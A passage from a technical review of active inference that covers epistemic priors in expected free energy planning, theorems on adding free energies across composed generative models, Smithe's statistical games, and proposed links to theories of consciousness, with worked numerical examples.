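In April 2025, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recovered G by changing the model. They added "epistemic priors", extra factors that favour informative situations. One gives more weight to policies that leave many future states open:

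p̃(π) = exp(entropy of the future states under π)

Another gives more weight to states that produce predictable observations:

p̃(s) = exp(−entropy of the observations in s)

A third covers unknown parameters of the model. They proved that the variational free energy of the enlarged model is the average of G over policies plus a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from its original predictions. In this version the preferences are over future states, not observations, and the complexity term also appears in the formula for the best plan.

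In the lamp example, if the state includes whether the lamp is on, the second prior gives each lit state twice the weight of each dark one. The plan is then 67/33, as in the formula. So one can get the standard rule from ordinary inference, but only by writing the preference for information into the model beforehand.

Several papers have developed the theorem. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the proof gives no procedure for finding the minimum, and supplies one. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) describes the result as minimising a bound on G, which is consistent with the complexity term never being negative. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) published a reviewed version under the original title, with an explicit assumption about how the agent's beliefs factorise. They also tested the method in three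 simulated environments, including a maze with a cue, and reported that the epistemic priors produced information-seeking behaviour.

The most important follow-up is *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, June 2026). It addresses the problem that the epistemic priors depend on the posterior they are supposed to help determine. Tull and colleagues complained of much the same circularity in the older treatment of G as a prior. Nuijten and colleagues remove the circularity by rewriting the priors as entropy terms added to the free energy. They note that without any added terms, minimising free energy is simply inference, with no special drive to explore.

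They also prove that the epistemic terms are not enough for proper planning. An agent that assumes it will reach its goal tends to assume that chance events will go its way, a known fault called optimistic inference. If the commuter assumes she will get what she prefers, she should believe that the coast road will get her there on time with probability 0.45 / 0.5, or 90%, although the real chance is 50%. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024, and the new proof combines it with the epistemic terms. In three grid-world environments, agents with both did better than agents that lacked either. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (October 2026) extends the original theorem to models with three groups of unknown parameters, again by adding priors.

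One can also leave G out, as Patrick Kenny does in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*. He treats future states and observations like any other hidden variables, and has the agent minimise a single divergence between its predictions and its model. The resulting criterion for choosing actions differs from one form of expected free energy by an entropy term, although Kenny notes that nobody in the active inference literature has used that form.

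### Preferences and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the main rival approach, a designer specifies a reward for each outcome and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. De Vries argues that active inference is more unified, because preferences are part of the agent's model and the drive to explore emerges from G, whereas reinforcement learning often needs an extra component for exploration. But his derivation of G uses the epistemic priors, so a designer still has to build in the drive to explore. The designer also has to specify the preferences, unless the agent learns them.

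Tull and colleagues mention a narrower disagreement about whether preferences should be a probability distribution or simply a value for each outcome. This hardly matters for choosing a policy, because multiplying C by a constant changes neither the exact plan nor the formula, so C doesn't need to sum to 1.

Whether the agent averages C or its logarithm matters more. Researchers who translate between the two approaches usually take C, the preference for an outcome, to be proportional to the exponential of the outcome's reward. Maximising expected reward then means minimising S, the first part of G, and the exact plan gives too little weight to bad outcomes. If C is itself the value of an outcome, the exact plan averages the right quantity. Neither reading justifies subtracting the information gain.

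## What does the account establish about whole agents and about consciousness?

Proponents of active inference want one principle to hold from a single neuron up to a whole brain. This requires an agent to be able to reduce its total free energy by having each part reduce its own. Tull and colleagues prove that the free energy of two joined models is the sum of the free energies of the parts, provided the agent's beliefs about the two parts are independent. They conclude that the agent can minimise the total by working on each part locally. That holds for parts side by side, but when one part feeds into another, the parts must also exchange messages. They prove nothing about consciousness and mention it only as a motivation and a topic for future work.

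### Models in layers

To build a large agent, one stacks open models, which are models with input wires, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The diagrams run up the page, so the layers that neuroscientists call "higher" are at the bottom. For example, the lowest wire might represent an overall plan of action, and the top wires the fine movements that execute it. The output wires can also represent successive moments, with time running faster towards the top. In one diagram, the top layer takes six steps for every step two layers below.

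Predictions flow up the page, and when an observation arrives, corrections flow back down. Once joined, the layers still form a single generative model.

### The two theorems

An open model has no prior over its input, so the definition of free energy has to change slightly. The agent now holds a belief q about the input i and the hidden state s together. For an observation w, which may be sharp or soft, the free energy is

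F(M, q, w) = −Σ q(i, s) · w(o) · log M(s, o | i) − H(q)

The first term is the average surprise under the model, and H(q) is the entropy of the belief. Without an input, this is the same variational free energy as before.

Theorem 45 concerns two models in sequence, where the output wire of M1 is the input wire of M2:

F(whole) = F(M1, q1, w1) + F(M2, q2, w2)

Here w2 is the observation from outside, and w1 is the agent's belief about the shared wire, which comes from q2. Theorem 46 gives the same sum for two models side by side, each with its own observation.

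The proofs are short and sound. A joined model multiplies the probabilities of its parts, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The entropies also sum because the theorems assume q1 and q2 are independent.

For models side by side with separate inputs, assuming that the two beliefs are independent does not raise the minimum free energy. Any dependence between them would lower their joint entropy and so raise the free energy. The agent can therefore reach the overall minimum by minimising each model's free energy separately.

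Neither theorem directly covers a wire that splits to feed two parts, as the policy wire does in the planning model. Theorem 46 assumes that beliefs about the two inputs are independent, but two copies of one variable always agree. The agent avoids this problem when planning by working through the policies one at a time. Both theorems concern only variational free energy, so they apply to perception. There is no similar result for the expected free energy G.

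### Messages between the parts

In a sequence, the belief q2 appears in both terms of the sum because it also supplies the observation for M1. Suppose one part of an agent, the forecaster, assigns probability 0.9 to a dry road and 0.1 to a wet one. Another part, the camera, detects a shine, which has probability 0.2 on a dry road and 0.8 on a wet one. The wire they share represents the state of the road.

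| | Belief that the road is dry | Forecaster's free energy | Camera's free energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the forecaster's alone | 100% | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.71 |
| Minimise the camera's alone | 20% | 1.86 | 0.00 | 1.86 |
| Minimise the total | 69% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1.35 |

Only the last row is the Bayesian posterior. The camera's model has no prior over the road, so minimising its free energy alone treats dry and wet as equally likely to begin with. The forecaster's free energy is lowest when the agent is certain of the likelier state, whatever the camera detects. (The road example is new here, as are the calculations below with the test strip. The totals are rounded separately.)

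The simple remedy in this case is for the forecaster to send its prior to the camera, which multiplies 0.9 by 0.2 and 0.1 by 0.8 to get 0.18 and 0.08. Dividing by their total gives 69% and 31%. In larger models, researchers normally use "message passing" algorithms, in which neighbouring parts repeatedly send each other summaries like this one. These algorithms usually run on undirected graphs, which Tull and colleagues consider less natural than directed diagrams for describing a model, since a model leads from causes to observations. They leave a categorical account of message passing to future work. Predictive processing already assumes that parts exchange messages in this way, so the missing account doesn't count against the theory, but adding up free energies only partly explains how the parts of a brain could cooperate.

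### The cost of independent beliefs

Messages do not remove the assumption of independence, which can mislead the agent even when its observation is definite. The smudged test strip is again an example, if such smudges appear on two-thirds of positive strips and one-third of negative ones. M1 links the patient's health to the test result, and M2 links the result to the smudge. The agent sees the smudge clearly but never learns the result.

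By Bayes' rule, the probability of illness is 6.7%, as it was by Pearl's rule earlier. But Theorem 45 requires the agent's belief about the patient's health to be independent of its belief about the result. This restriction raises the lowest total free energy from 0.744 to 0.774, and the agent's probability of illness moves from 5% to 4.0%, which is again the wrong direction.

Here the VFE update happens inside the agent. M1 receives the belief about the result as a soft observation, and minimising free energy on a soft observation caused the earlier problem. Jacobs's objection to that rule therefore matters for layered models even if all the agent's outside observations are sharp. If the test never erred, the agent could keep its free energy finite only by becoming certain of both the result and the patient's health.

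### Smithe's other ways of joining agents

Smithe had already worked out a version that avoids this in *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (2023). He attached a loss function to each part of an agent and called the combination a statistical game. Each part has a channel that makes predictions and an approximate inverse that infers causes. The inverse depends on a prior that the part receives from the one before it. When two games join in sequence, the loss of the earlier part is averaged over the values that the later part infers for the variable they share.

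The agent can then hold a different belief about the patient's health for each possible test result. If each part minimises its own free energy given the prior it receives, the agent reaches the exact answer, 6.7%. However, the free energies of the parts no longer add up exactly to that of the whole agent. Smithe shows that the divergence part of free energy adds up but the surprise part does not. In the road example, the camera now starts from the forecaster's prior, so its free energy of 1.35 is already that of the whole agent. The forecaster adds 0.78 for the surprise of the road's state, which brings the sum to 2.13.

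For games side by side, there is a different correction, which depends on whether the agent's prior beliefs about the two parts are correlated. It is the average, over the inferred causes x and x′, of

log(p(x) · p(x′) / p(x, x′))

This correction is zero if the prior treats the causes as independent. Suppose two people in a household each have a 5% chance of being ill, but the chance that both are ill is 4% because the disease is contagious. If the agent becomes certain that both are ill, the correction is log(0.05 × 0.05 / 0.04), or about −2.77. Adding the two free energies without this correction would make the conclusion look much more surprising than it is. Smithe's approach describes what happens where parts are joined more accurately than the two theorems do.

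Both papers assume that the agent's possible observations and actions are fixed. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) asks how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car. Smithe proposes giving each model an explicit interface, in which the available inputs can depend on the agent's current configuration, much as what a person senses depends on whether their eyes are open. An agent is then a generative model and a controller that fits the other side of the model's interface. The controller infers the present state and chooses actions, and connecting it to the model lets the agent run the model forward in time.

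Such an agent can also manage others. A manager passes actions down to the lower agents and receives their predictions, and together they have a single interface to the outside. Smithe sketches how ordinary layered active inference would be a special case. Agents could also change their own structure. Since only some actions would be valid in each state, one could check a policy for errors much as a compiler checks a program. Smithe presents this checking as a step towards safer artificial agents. However, the paper announces work in progress and has no theorem on how free energy adds up across a manager and the agents it manages.

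### Does every part have a model?

The theorems on free energy start from parts that already have generative models. Applying them to a neuron would first require showing that the neuron has such a model.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, study the related question of when one can interpret a physical system as reasoning about its surroundings. They start from the principle in control theory that, under certain assumptions, a controller that can counteract disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. By a model they mean a simpler system whose states change in step with those of the larger one. For example, a clock that switches on a greenhouse heater at dusk goes from "day" to "night" as the world outside does. Each clock reading corresponds to a set of outside conditions, and one can treat that set as a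 belief about them.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that such beliefs change consistently with a version of Bayesian updating that lists possibilities without giving them probabilities. This falls well short of showing that a neuron minimises free energy. The beliefs never respond to observations, because Baltieri and colleagues assume that the controller needs no input once it has reached its target. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for a controller that must keep correcting for noise, as a neuron presumably must.

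In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) take on the broader project of comparing agent designs. They describe an agent's architecture by the ways its modules may connect, separately from the algorithms inside them. They name active inference as a candidate, but their four case studies cover reinforcement learning, a causal version of it, schema-based learning and AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. One of their theorems gives conditions under which AIXI can't be split into independent modules, so whether an agent can be split this way depends on its design.

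These two papers and *Structured Active Inference* share the general approach of "Active Inference in String Diagrams", but none of them cites it or builds on its theorems.

### Consciousness

Proponents of integrated information theory start from properties they consider essential to experience and infer what a physical system must be like to have them. To apply the theory, one calculates how much a system's present state reveals about its past and future, compared with a baseline of random disturbance. One then cuts the system into parts, replaces the signals between them with noise, and measures how much of that information is lost. The result, Φ, is supposed to measure how conscious the system is. Tull and Kleiner had already formalised this theory in much the same kind of category as "Active Inference in String Diagrams" uses.

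"Active Inference in String Diagrams" has no counterpart to Φ, and none of its definitions assigns an amount or kind of experience to a generative model. Tull and colleagues say only that they hope to use their diagrams to account for existing proposals about consciousness, and they cite two.

One is a 2020 paper by the philosopher Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. They propose predictive processing as a systematic way to look for the neural correlates of consciousness, by matching features of experience to predictions, errors and other quantities in the brain's model. They do not regard it as a theory of consciousness in itself. The diagrams already describe layered predictions, so they could supply part of the model that connects experience to neurons. They could not yet supply the errors, which are part of the missing account of message passing. They also contain nothing that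 represents neurons or experiences, so the matching would need additional mathematics.

In 2021, George Deane made the more committed proposal that experience depends on a deep model of the self, in which the agent infers how predictable the outcomes of its own actions are. Much of this fits the diagrams well. An agent can treat reliability as one more hidden variable, whose wire feeds into the boxes for observations and for changes in the world, just as the choice of clinic affected the accuracy of the test. A bottom layer could then track how reliable the agent's actions are in general. Such a diagram would describe an agent that estimates its own reliability, but the claim that this agent has experiences would be a separate assumption, so someone could accept every equation and reject Deane's theory.

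### A bridge to integrated information?

Tull and Kleiner have worked on both theories, which share diagrams but treat the division of a system differently. Φ measures what is lost when one cuts a system into parts, whereas Theorems 45 and 46 give conditions under which nothing is lost. These are consistent because Φ concerns the physical interactions in a system and the theorems concern an agent's beliefs. Still, a sum that assumes independent beliefs leaves out the dependence between parts, where one would naturally look for something like integration.

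*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, a thesis by Alexander Kearney of the University of Oxford, instead defines information as the deviation of a system's actual behaviour from a baseline. Kearney finds the baseline by maximizing the entropy of the distribution over the system's possible histories, subject to certain constraints. From this definition, Kearney recovers the distributions over past and future states used to calculate Φ in integrated information theory. For systems driven by forces and random noise, active inference is a mathematical dual of this entropy-maximizing method. In two kinds of model, the measure of information also equals prediction error.

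Some experimental evidence supports a connection. In a study of cultured neurons that Kearney cites, Φ correlated strongly (Spearman's ρ = 0.879) with Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation shifts a system's beliefs. Earlier work with simulated creatures found that Φ fluctuated with the surprise of their sensory input.

There is also a considerable case against a full unification, much of which Kearney sets out. The two theories can make substantially different predictions, so some researchers have set up joint experiments to test one against the other. The free energy principle is not a theory of what consciousness is, while integrated information theory starts from experience. Critics have also found inconsistencies between versions of Φ, so a link to one version may not hold for another. Kearney's equivalence is between prediction error and information, but a system can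 carry a lot of information without being integrated.

A less ambitious explanation for the correlation in cultured neurons is that learning changes both Bayesian surprise and Φ. A better test would be a highly integrated system that has stopped learning because it predicts its input almost perfectly. Its Bayesian surprise would be close to zero, but its Φ could still be high.
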